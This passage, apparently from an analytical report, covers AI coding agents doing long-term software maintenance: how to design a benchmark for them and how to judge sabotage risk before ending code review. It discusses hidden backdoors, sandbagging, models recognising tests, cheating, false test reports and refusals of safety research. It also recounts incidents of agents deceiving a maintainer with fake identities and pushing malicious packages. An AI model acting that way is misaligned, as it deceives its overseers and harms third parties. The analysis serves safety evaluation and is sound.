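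Ordinary code review would probably have missed the attack. Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data, although no test in the first release used them. The attacker added the instruction that unpacked and ran them only to the packaged release files, which most people install without reading, and not to the repository. Someone who bisected the repository could have built every version and never seen the slow login. Comparing the release files with the repository would have revealed the extra line, and that comparison is easy to automate.

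Encouragingly, Freund found the backdoor when it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. But he found it because it was slow and buggy, and he was curious about a half-second delay. We don't know how many better-made backdoors have gone unnoticed. An agent that can measure the speed of its own code could make sure that a backdoor caused no noticeable delay.

### From a suspicious change to a judgment of intent

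Suppose the programmers have found a bad change, and the agent's log contains a warning sign, such as a false statement that it had tested the code. Assume that one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur, and that the sign appears in the logs of 50% of saboteurs and 2% of honest agents. Most agents whose logs contain the sign would then be honest, even though it is 25 times as common among saboteurs.

Now imagine 100,000 agents. Of the 100 saboteurs, 50 show the sign. Of the 99,900 honest agents, 1,998 show it too. The chance that an agent with the sign is a saboteur is therefore

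$$\frac{50}{50 + 1998} = 2.4\%$$

The evidence has made sabotage about 24 times as likely as before, but an innocent explanation is still far more likely. The probability of sabotage also depends heavily on the assumed share of agents that are saboteurs, which nobody knows. If it were one in 100, the probability would be 20%.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 38%, and a third to 94%, but only if the signs are independent. A false claim about testing, a missing test and a vague commit message could all come from one agent taking shortcuts, and would then count as little more than one sign.

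It is more useful to look for signs that honest agents almost never show. Suppose only 1% of saboteurs leave a certain sign, but just one honest agent in a million does. Finding it would raise the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 91%. The xz backdoor left two signs of this kind, both hard to explain innocently in a compression library. It checked whether certain debugging tools were running, apparently to avoid analysis, and it hid its code in fake test files.

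It was still unclear who was responsible, since someone might have broken into the computer of the developer who submitted the files. Freund thought this less likely because the developer had been active for several weeks and had used public mailing lists to discuss supposed fixes for the backdoor's side effects. Delalande replied to Freund's report the same day in *Re* (2024), asking for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel changes that involved the same person. This was reasonable even before anyone had proved who was to blame, because rereading code takes little effort and doesn't require accusing anyone.

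Courts have run into similar problems with doctors and nurses suspected of killing patients. In most murder cases, it is clear that someone committed a murder, and the police have to find out who. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a doctor or nurse is suspected, investigators must also work out whether there was a murder at all.

Statistical monitoring can help in such cases. *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (Royal Statistical Society, 2022) reports that after the doctor Harold Shipman was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, statisticians argued that better monitoring of deaths could have saved some of his victims. But an unusual cluster can also lead to a wrongful conviction. The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, discussed in *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues,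 2021), received a life sentence and was acquitted only in 2010. In Leiden University's *In a normal murder case, you actually have a body* (2023), the statistician Richard Gill explains that investigators who see a suspicious cluster may assume there is a murderer and then focus on evidence that fits.

A company with many agents could easily mistake bad luck for sabotage. If it tested 1,000 honest agents with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, about 25 would look significantly worse than normal by chance. Anyone who then searched those agents' logs for something odd would probably find it. The company should therefore write down what would count as a sign of sabotage before opening the logs. It should also mix the suspect agent's patches with patches from other agents, without telling reviewers which agent wrote each one.

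## Designing a maintenance test for long-running agents

A maintenance test could give a coding agent 50 existing programs and 40 successive requests for each, or 2,000 changes in all, with nobody correcting its work. The closest existing test is BOBA-Bench, from Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). It has 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects, and each agent builds on its own code throughout a chain. On average, ten agents ended 51% of chains with every hidden test passing, and completed 39% without a failure at any step. The problems the researchers had while building the benchmark are as useful to a test designer as the scores.

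### Programs the model has not seen

Each program should be at least three years old and have 20,000 to 500,000 lines of code. Most programs in SWE-Maintain are much smaller, and Pan and colleagues left out any with more than 150,000 lines to keep the tests manageable. Large programs are worth including because a forgotten copy of the "add 24" line can go unnoticed in them, though they take longer to set up and run. The age requirement favors well-kept programs, since neglected ones tend to be abandoned early, so about ten of the 50 should be programs that their own developers consider a mess.

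BOBA-Bench, SWE-CI and SWE-Maintain include only Python, so a test with ten programs in each of five languages would show whether results from Python carry over to other languages. Ten programs per language are too few to rank the languages, so any differences between them would only be suggestive.

Forty of the programs should be private, because a model may have read the answers to public tasks in training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

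A model can learn a fix without seeing the pull request, because the fix usually stays in the code and developers train models on recent copies of it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for tasks that had probably leaked this way. Removing those tasks lowered the success rates of the top ten entries on two benchmarks by more than a fifth on medium-difficulty tasks. The drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, so contamination may distort scores less than it used to.

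BOBA-Bench provides similar evidence. When given the first 40% of a piece of a developer's change, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the rest almost word for word in 19.2% of cases. Its completion rate was 4.6 percentage points lower on the projects it had memorized than on the others, but the confidence interval runs from −17.6 to +7.9, so memorization could still give a useful advantage. Model developers can also screen out memorized tasks, as *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports Anthropic did for Opus 4.7, but a screen may miss cases where a model remembers the idea of a fix and writes it differently.

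With private code, outsiders can't inspect the tasks, and every run sends the code to the company that made the model. The owners would need a contract that bans training on it, and the designers should replace some of the programs each year. The other ten programs can be public so that anyone can check how the test works. Their requests can be based on changes made after the newest model's training ended, but these will go out of date quickly. Only one of BOBA-Bench's 4,404 distinct requests was newer than the earliest training cutoff that Cuadron and Gupta compared.

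An agent can also find the answer during the test. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the public files for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, can contain the project's later history, which an agent can read with an ordinary Git command. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from that history. Test designers must delete everything from after the test's starting point in the project's history, including installed packages that contain newer versions of the program.

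### Forty requests for each program

Forty requests are about a month's work for one developer at the company that doubled its output with AI. Shorter sequences may end before bad code causes much trouble. Cuadron and Gupta describe the risk of a first failure as roughly constant over their 20 requests, but it appears to rise in their figures. The risk per request, averaged over the ten agents, was 3.7% in the first five requests and 5.3% in the last five. Those figures cover only chains with no failure so far, which are probably the easier ones, so the rise for a typical chain may be steeper. The rise may come from earlier bad code, or later requests may be harder. A longer sequence, with the same requests also tried on the developers' code, would help to separate these explanations.

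Of the 40 requests, 14 are for adding or changing features, 10 for adapting the program to its environment (mostly by upgrading the external packages it depends on), 9 for fixing bugs, 4 for clean-up and 3 for handling a TODO. This mix roughly follows the old textbook shares for maintenance work, for lack of better figures. If the test reports results for each type separately, readers whose own work has a different mix can reweight them.

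Automatic collection would miss some of these types. Pan and colleagues excluded changes that only upgraded dependencies or restructured code, because their method needs a fail-to-pass test for every task. Someone has to pick such tasks by hand and write checks for them. Zhu and colleagues prefer handwritten tasks anyway, because the intended design in a real project is often unclear. However, the author of a handwritten task may set traps that seldom occur in real work.

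To limit this, each program's maintainers should choose most of the requests from their own recent changes and supply a working solution for each request. They should finalize all 40 before any agent starts. At least ten should build on an earlier request, as the request for weekend hires builds on the fix for overnight hires. Deng and colleagues point out that single commits are often trivial, while a whole release doesn't show the order in which the work happened. Requests should therefore be between the two in size, taking a programmer from one hour to two days, with an average of about four hours.

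### Requests and tests that agree

The maintainers also write the requests, in the words they would use with a colleague. In existing benchmarks, the median request ranges from 24 words in SWE-Maintain to 493 in BOBA-Bench, where an AI model wrote the requests from the hidden tests. Short requests are realistic but may leave out a requirement that the tests check. Adding detail makes the test fairer but removes some of the work of finding out what people want, which is a large part of maintenance.

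A compromise is a short request backed by a fact sheet that the agent can't see. If the agent asks a question, a separate model answers it using only the fact sheet. That model might reveal too much, so someone should read a sample of its answers.

Even carefully checked benchmarks contain many faulty tests. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had trouble with and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. In one task, the tests use a `get_annotation` function that the request never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function any other name. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated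 that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

Sequences make this problem worse. If only 2% of requests had a faulty test, 55% of 40-request sequences would contain at least one. Sequences can also have a fault that snapshot benchmarks can't, where a test passes only if the agent handled an earlier request the same way the developers did. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains after evaluation runs revealed this fault in them.

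In all, they discarded 159 of their 439 candidate chains. They dropped 32 because of tricks in test environments that an AI model had repaired, such as code that turned a passing result into a failure so that the task would look valid. After this filtering, a judge model still blamed the tests for 795 of the agents' 4,787 failures (17%). Other attempts at nearly all of these requests passed, so many of the tests may be strict rather than impossible.

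Before the real test, agents from two companies should attempt every request on the developers' code. A programmer should then read each request that neither agent solves and decide whether it is hard or unfair. This could take a lot of reading, since two models failed to solve a fifth of BOBA-Bench's requests in 16 attempts. Discarding those requests unread would save time but would remove the hardest work. The programmer should also check a sample of the solved requests for weak tests, because a passing result doesn't reveal that a test is too weak.

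The agent can read, run and edit the project's own tests. It needs to edit them because new requests change how the software should behave. By the end of a BOBA-Bench chain, the developers' later changes had overridden 24.5% of the tests for earlier requests. The hidden tests stay on a separate computer, so the agent can't raise its score by deleting them. Each request starts a fresh session, but the agent can leave notes in the repository.

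Keeping the tests hidden also keeps the agent from learning about its failures, whereas a real team would normally add tests for each finished request. In BOBA-Bench, telling agents only that a request had failed verification, and allowing them one repair attempt, raised completion by 1 to 22 points. Each sequence should therefore run twice, once without feedback and once with each request's tests added to the project after the agent submits its work. Comparing the two runs shows how much ordinary checking improves on what the agent does alone.

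### Five scores or one

| Measure | How to score it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New task done | Share of requests whose hidden tests pass | Faulty tests |
| Earlier behavior kept | Changes that break a valid older test, per 100 requests, and how long each fault lasts | Misses behavior that no test covers |
| Debt repaid | The TODO score, plus hidden structural checks for clean-ups | A check may reject a sound design |
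| Later work made easier or harder | A fixed reference agent tries five extra requests on the agent's final code and on the developers' | Small effects disappear in the noise |
| Honesty of reports | False or misleading statements per 100 reports, checked against the agent's log | Judges must tell lies from mistakes |

The second measure should include how long each fault lasts, because agents rarely go back and fix earlier faults. In BOBA-Bench, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

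The fourth measure can detect only large effects. If 15% of the 250 pairs of attempts had different results on the two versions, the margin of error would be about 5 points before allowing for similarities within each program. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents did only 1 point worse on their own code than on the developers' when both had passed every hidden test. Repeating each attempt several times would reduce the noise, but the measure could still miss an effect that small.

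To score honesty, the judges should compare the agent's report with what the agent knew. In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but work submitted after a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely less than the 8.6% for all submissions. An agent can therefore truthfully report that "all my tests pass" when its code is broken. It should lose honesty points for claiming a test run that never happened or leaving out a failure it saw, but not for a bug it didn't know about, which the first two measures already count.

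There is a reasonable case for merging the five scores. Anyone choosing an agent has to weigh them somehow, and a published formula lets everyone see the weights. It also stops companies from advertising whichever score looks best.

But a total can hide differences that matter to the program's owner. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash completed nearly the same share of BOBA-Bench's chains (51.5% and 51.1%), but Fable 5 broke a passing test in 40.5% of its attempts, compared with 30.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash. An agent could also make up for false reports in its total by adding more features, which few owners would accept.

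It seems better to publish the five scores separately and set limits for regressions and dishonest reports in advance. An agent that exceeds either limit fails, however many features it adds. The limits implicitly weight the scores, and a tiny difference can decide whether an agent passes, but users can see the limits and dispute them.

### Why 2,000 changes count as 680

Forty changes to one program share code, tests and often earlier mistakes, so their results tend to be similar and provide less information than results from 40 changes to 40 different programs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to tests of AI models.

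Let $n$ be the total number of changes, $m$ the number per repository, and $\rho$ the within-repository correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between repositories. The effective number of independent changes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{2000}{1 + 39 \times 0.05} \approx 678$$

With 678 independent changes, a measured regression rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If all 2,000 changes were independent, the margin would be 1.0 points.

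The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. For SWE-bench Verified, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives a median of 0.034 across past submissions, with the middle half between 0.024 and 0.049. Those tasks all started from human code, though. In a sequence, one early mistake can spoil dozens of later requests, so the correlation could be much higher. This is how the effective number changes:

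| Design | Total changes | ρ = 0.034 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 repositories, 40 requests each | 2,000 | 860 | 678 | 227 |
| 50 repositories, 80 requests each | 4,000 | 1,085 | 808 | 238 |
| 100 repositories, 20 requests each | 2,000 | 1,215 | 1,026 | 417 |
| 200 repositories, 10 requests each | 2,000 | 1,531 | 1,379 | 714 |

Doubling the length of the sequences adds little precision. With a correlation of 0.05, 50 repositories can't provide more information than $50/0.05$, or 1,000, independent changes, however many requests each one has. More repositories with shorter sequences would measure the regression rate more precisely, but they would provide less evidence about what happens after the twentieth request, which is the reason for running a long test. Each new repository also needs its own tests and maintainers.

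To calculate margins of error, analysts should resample whole repositories instead of single changes, as Pan et al. and Cuadron & Gupta did. Clustering has less effect on comparisons between two agents given the same requests, because much of the shared difficulty cancels out. Running each sequence several times reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't make the 50 programs more representative of all software.

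### A human comparison group

The developers' original changes are not a fair human baseline, because the designers keep only tests that those changes pass, so the developers would get a perfect score. A fair comparison needs people who carry out the same requests without seeing the original solutions.

If 20 programmers each took over one of the programs and handled its first 20 requests, they would make 400 changes. At four hours per change and $100 an hour, that would cost $160,000. Having people make all 2,000 changes would cost $800,000. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that agents cost an average of $9 to $22 per chain of 20 requests, depending on the model. At those rates, one run of the whole test would cost about $900 to $2,200, though larger programs would cost more.

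With a correlation of 0.05, the 400 human changes give about as much information as 205 independent ones. A human regression rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the comparison could distinguish it from 12% but not from 7%. The true margin would be wider because each program has only one programmer, so differences in skill add to the differences between programs.

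The programmers in the comparison group should be new to the code, as the agent is, although they will remember earlier requests and an agent starting a fresh session won't. Banning AI tools gives the clearest contrast between people and agents, but programmers who work without AI are no longer typical. If there is money for a second group, its members should use agents and review the results. A company deciding whether to stop reviewing its agents' work would learn more from that group than from people coding by hand.

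### A blind audit

Hidden tests can't find every problem, so experienced programmers should also read 300 of the agent's changes, six drawn at random from each program, mixed with 100 from the human group. They aren't told who wrote each change. Some will guess from the style, and they should record their guesses so that the analysts can check whether guessing affected their verdicts.

To measure the auditors' accuracy, the designers add 40 defective changes and 40 correct ones. The defective changes should be real agent mistakes that hidden tests exposed, each paired with a correct change by the same agent for the same request. The correct changes show how often the auditors raise false alarms. Because tests can find all the planted defects, the auditors may do worse on defects that no test covers. At an hour per change, reading all 480 changes would cost $48,000.

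AI auditors would be cheaper but aren't yet good enough to do this alone. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 1,090 pairs of this kind. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 11% of the wrong changes when it had to accept or reject each change as a whole. It did much better in Yang and colleagues' study, where it wasn't penalized for mistaken comments. An agent should never audit its own work, because even the three strict models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'.

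### What the test would leave out

Published accounts of agent-maintained projects cover some of what a test can't. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal OpenAI product for which Codex agents wrote every line of code. In five months, a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase grew to about a million lines. Engineers could review changes but didn't have to, and hundreds of people at the company used the product.

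The agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and at first the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote its standards into the repository as rules, some enforced by automatic checks, and had agents continuously look for violations and fix them.

This is good evidence that agents can keep a large program in use for months when skilled people direct them. We can't infer much about their reliability from it, because OpenAI sells Codex and Lopopolo gives no regression rate or comparison group. HumanLayer, which left questionable code in place, eventually abandoned its agents' work. The contrast suggests that constant clean-up matters, but two companies' accounts of their own projects aren't enough to establish that.

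Four things remain out of reach of the 40-request test:

- **Years of use.** A month's worth of changes can't show whether a program will still be easy to change in five years. Lopopolo writes that OpenAI doesn't know this about its own product either.
- **Changing teams.** One agent does all 40 requests, while a real program passes between people and successive models. Replacing the agent after request 20 would test a single handover.
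- **Unwritten requirements.** The fact sheets contain only what the maintainers thought to write down. Lopopolo's team had to move decisions from chat threads into the repository because the agents couldn't see them anywhere else, and people often notice such a rule only after someone breaks it.
- **Real users.** Nobody pays the bills that the test programs produce, so no customer complains about a wrong one or finds a use for the software that its developers never imagined. An agent may also work differently if it realizes that nobody depends on the result.

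## What maintenance performance shows about the risk of autonomy

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent has handled every request for a year, and nobody has found anything worse than an occasional regression. The owner now wants it to merge and release its own changes without anyone reading them. The risk depends on the agent's ability to do serious harm, its inclination to do so, and the opportunities it gets. The year's work is better evidence for some of these than for others:

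| | Question | Evidence from the year's work |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Could it do serious harm and keep it hidden? | Plenty about its programming, little about its skill at hiding things |
| Inclination | Would it try to do harm, or accept harm as the price of finishing a task? | Some about everyday requests, little about unusual ones |
| Opportunity | What can it reach, and who checks its work? | Very little, because the owner decides this |

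Serious harm requires all three, so the owner can keep the risk low by limiting any one of them. Ending code review would give the agent more opportunity. The past year can't show how the agent would behave without review, because somebody read every change.

An agent with a bad maintenance record can seem too clumsy to do lasting harm in secret, and one with a good record can seem trustworthy. Anyone who accepts both arguments will find almost any record reassuring, which is a good reason to check their premises. A third argument is that careless maintenance is dangerous in itself.

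### Too unreliable to do lasting harm

The argument from incapacity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lasting, hidden harm takes many difficult steps.
2. The agent often fails at long, difficult tasks.
3. It would fail as often when doing hidden harm, and some of the failures would be visible.
4. Therefore, people would catch it before it did lasting harm.

Anthropic (2025) relied partly on this argument in its pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. (Anthropic's reports cover sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe, so sabotaging a billing program wouldn't count.) Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that took more than "tens of minutes" of autonomous work, even in small codebases. It sometimes got basic arithmetic wrong or imported functions that didn't exist. When researchers gave it a secret side task and let it reason at length, it couldn't avoid mentioning the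 task. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

Unreliability can be reassuring because an unreliable agent is unlikely to carry out a long plan without a visible slip. If an agent has a 95% chance of avoiding a visible slip at each step, it has only an 8% chance of completing 50 steps without one. But this reassurance weakens quickly as agents improve. At 99% per step the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%.

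An agent might also pretend to be unreliable. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4, because it had trained the model hard to be reliable and because unreliability limited how much people used the model and what they let it do. Opus 4 also fitted a gradual trend across models. If its unreliability were fake, models would have had to jump from being truly unreliable to being both reliable and good at hiding it. These are good arguments about a model from 2025.

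The claim that lasting harm takes many steps is harder to defend, because one small change to code may do lasting harm. A 95% chance of avoiding a mistake is enough for an agent that needs to act only once. Anthropic conceded in the pilot report that its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions. Unreliability may also help a saboteur, since one more bug from an agent that often writes bugs looks ordinary.

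In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the most harmful changes are hard to make. The report considered backdoors that a model might plant for its successors. Such a backdoor would have to be easy for a later model to find, hard for staff to notice, and more useful than the system's existing weaknesses. Anthropic thought that planting one would take strategic planning or many attempts, and that catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then look for the rest.

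Imperfect checks are likely to catch a saboteur only if the harm takes many attempts. Checks that catch 10% of attempts have an 88% chance of catching at least one out of 20, but only a 10% chance if the saboteur needs just one attempt. A saboteur in the bicycle shop could also do damage with far less planning, because the shop loses money on the €8 weekend bill without any help from a later model.

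### From failing at the work to failing to hide it

The premise that agents fail at long tasks was already weak by February. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of a researcher was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that three months of better tools could let it replace an entry-level researcher. Staff also said that it had trouble keeping track of large codebases, so a weakness in maintenance was part of the case for safety. Anthropic admitted that this case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

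METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* criticized the survey. Five of the 16 employees had first answered that such a replacement was likely or already possible, but changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. METR wanted tests that could establish an upper bound on the model's abilities, and falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

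By April, Anthropic had largely stopped arguing that the risk was low because its models lacked the necessary abilities. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) said that Claude Mythos Preview might be able to do every task the company's risk scenarios required, given enough computing power, no monitoring, and the freedom to fail and try again. Anthropic now relied on the narrower claim that the model couldn't reliably do these tasks in secret or without practice.

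The evidence for that claim is only moderately strong. In one test, Mythos Preview completed secret side tasks undetected in about 3.8% of attempts when it reasoned at length, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic notes that the test may have been unrealistically hard, because the secret was in the model's instructions and the model could accidentally reveal it in its answers. A goal of the model's own might be easier to hide. The model could probably also tell that it was being tested, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had underperformed on purpose.

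Agents still fail at long maintenance jobs, and the best model on Multi-step SWE completed only 18.5% of its chains. These failures don't show that agents are incapable of sabotage, because sabotage requires only one harmful change that works and looks innocent, while completing a chain requires passing every hidden test over 15 steps. Even agents that fail most of their chains write plenty of code that people accept.

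### A long clean history

The argument from track record suits a more capable agent:

1. The agent has worked for a long time, and nobody has found deliberate harm in its work.
2. If it were inclined to do harm, it would have done some by now, and somebody would have noticed.
3. Its future work will resemble its past work.
4. Therefore, people can safely check it less.

A clean record proves less the more likely a saboteur would be to have one too. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur, and half of all saboteurs would be detected within a year. A clean year then reduces the chance that an agent is a saboteur to about 1 in 2,000. But if most saboteurs would wait for a better opportunity and only 5% would be detected, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,050. Thousands of clean changes to the price list add little evidence if a saboteur would have left the price list alone. Similarly, 300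 clean audits can put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of serious defects, but only for changes like those in the sample.

Anthropic used this argument for Opus 4.6. People had used earlier Claude models widely without finding signs of a consistent dangerous goal, and Opus 4.6 closely resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged that the argument works only if the two models had similar training and abilities and people had watched the older one closely. It also wrote that a model might do nothing noticeable for many months to avoid getting caught, though Anthropic thought this very unlikely.

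METR thought even the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 might be too large for strong reassurance. Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger step. The bicycle shop has the same problem. New Claude models come out every few months, so the shop's clean year may combine short periods of work by several models.

METR also relied on Opus 4.6's track record, writing that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic argument about the risk from models that automate AI research. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. A few weeks without a major incident are reasonable evidence against sudden,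 obvious disasters, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor, which may do nothing until someone uses it.

An agent may also behave differently when its work changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how Claude models handle research on AI safety. Anthropic reports that earlier models sometimes refused this research, especially in AISI's tests, and that Opus 4.6 was much better in this respect. Routine maintenance, such as a year of fixing billing code, would not have revealed these refusals.

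Simulations provide more worrying evidence. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published case studies in which frontier models, acting as agents in high-stakes scenarios, secretly changed code. The studies show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would.

A track record is still of some use if the owner extends the agent's freedom gradually. The agent could first release changes to the help pages without review, while people kept reviewing anything that affected payments. Each new permission would start a new record. This is slow, and it can't expose an agent that waits for the final permission before behaving badly, but it would limit the damage from one that behaves badly as soon as its work becomes unfamiliar.

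### Models that recognize tests

The owner could also test the agent by giving it fake opportunities to do harm. But models can often recognize such tests and may behave better in them. In its February report, Anthropic called this the biggest challenge in assessing a model's alignment, meaning whether its behavior matches what its developers intend. The company made its tests more realistic, suppressed internal signals linked to the model's belief that it was being tested, and studied real use by its own staff. It concluded that the problem was under control for Opus 4.6.

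METR was less convinced, because it expected models to see that the scenarios were artificial. It thought the results would be weak evidence until someone studied how often models did so and how it changed their behavior. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice the rate for Opus 4.5, although METR warned that the comparison wasn't rigorous. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals. Anthropic later found that recognizing tests often affected Mythos 5.2's choices in audits, which makes METR's doubts look justified.

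Real maintenance has an advantage here because the shop's billing program has none of a test's giveaways. But an agent can mistake real work for a test and behave worse as a result. Anthropic analyzed an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this even clearer, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief that nothing was real can't fully explain what it did.

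### Nine runs out of 43

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a similar case. In late July, AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs on simulated networks. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

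In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, this was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent deceiving a real person at length without being told to.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but this isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary work. Some tasks had faulty instructions that led the agent to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. The runs weren't independent either, because later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

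Faulty instructions only partly explain the agent's behavior, since in some runs it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI concludes that it acted as it did to complete its task. It was willing to harm other people to do what AISI had asked, but it was not sabotaging AISI's work. A maintenance record would be a poor guide to this inclination, because most maintenance requests can be completed within the rules. An agent could fix bugs honestly for a year before it met an obstacle that led it to break the rules.

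The maintainer's code review stopped the malicious code. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. The shop's owner plans to remove the same kind of check.

### How Anthropic rates harm through code

Anthropic's February and April reports describe three ways a model could do harm through code and research. For each, Anthropic rates how much protection comes from the model probably not being inclined to do the harm and how much comes from monitoring.

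| Possible harm | What it would take | Protection from lack of inclination | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor safety research, including buggy code | Many simple actions | Strong in February, moderate in April | Weak in both |
| A few well-chosen bugs or altered experiments | Few but difficult actions | Moderate in both | Moderate in both |
| Backdoors for later models | Few but difficult actions | Moderate in both | Moderate in both |

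Of these, deliberately poor work most resembles a degraded maintenance record, and monitoring protects against it least. Each bug can look like an honest mistake, and a model may not need to reason about it in writing, so monitors have little to find. Anthropic also relies on staff noticing if the work gets much worse, and on the review and testing it uses to catch honest mistakes. It expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable. A good maintenance record can therefore indirectly increase the risk of sabotage, because it can lead people to drop the checks that would have caught it.

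Anthropic thought Mythos Preview would most likely introduce a new security weakness by taking a shortcut. The model sometimes got past obstacles by ignoring instructions, and it might leave a hole in the code if that helped it finish a task. It was usually open about such actions. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty about them, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses. The real rate could be higher because the monitoring may have missed some cases.

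Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 and "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview seemed to be Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, but Anthropic rated its risk higher because it was also much more capable and worked more independently.

On August 14, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that Anthropic's individual arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two explanations are consistent, since unexpected incidents are a good reason to trust the arguments less. Anthropic's report covers events up to July 15, so AISI's runs later that month came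 too late for a full analysis.

The change is hard to interpret because neither label corresponds to a number. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it didn't understand the ways a model might cause a catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. The August rating also depends heavily on the claim that models are bad at acting in secret. If that claim is wrong, the absence of known sabotage is much weaker evidence of low risk.

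Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies' safety claims, doubts that Anthropic would notice sabotage. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. This makes the absence of detected sabotage weaker evidence that none occurred, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has missed any.

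METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the model added little catastrophic risk through backdoors. It only "mostly" agreed with the conclusion about deliberately poor research, because that conclusion relied on alignment tests METR considered too insensitive. It also recommended that Anthropic extend its automatic monitoring of Claude Code from about 10% of use to nearly all of it.

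Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review, which limited METR's independence. It didn't, and METR says the one passage it reworded at Anthropic's request was unimportant to its conclusions. Anthropic gave METR unredacted text and answered its questions for the review, and METR had already examined an earlier Anthropic report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers several developers, but METR says that project was not designed to provide robust accountability either.

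### Carelessness at scale

An agent doesn't need bad intentions to be dangerous. The argument from carelessness goes as follows:

1. Even a well-meaning agent makes some serious mistakes.
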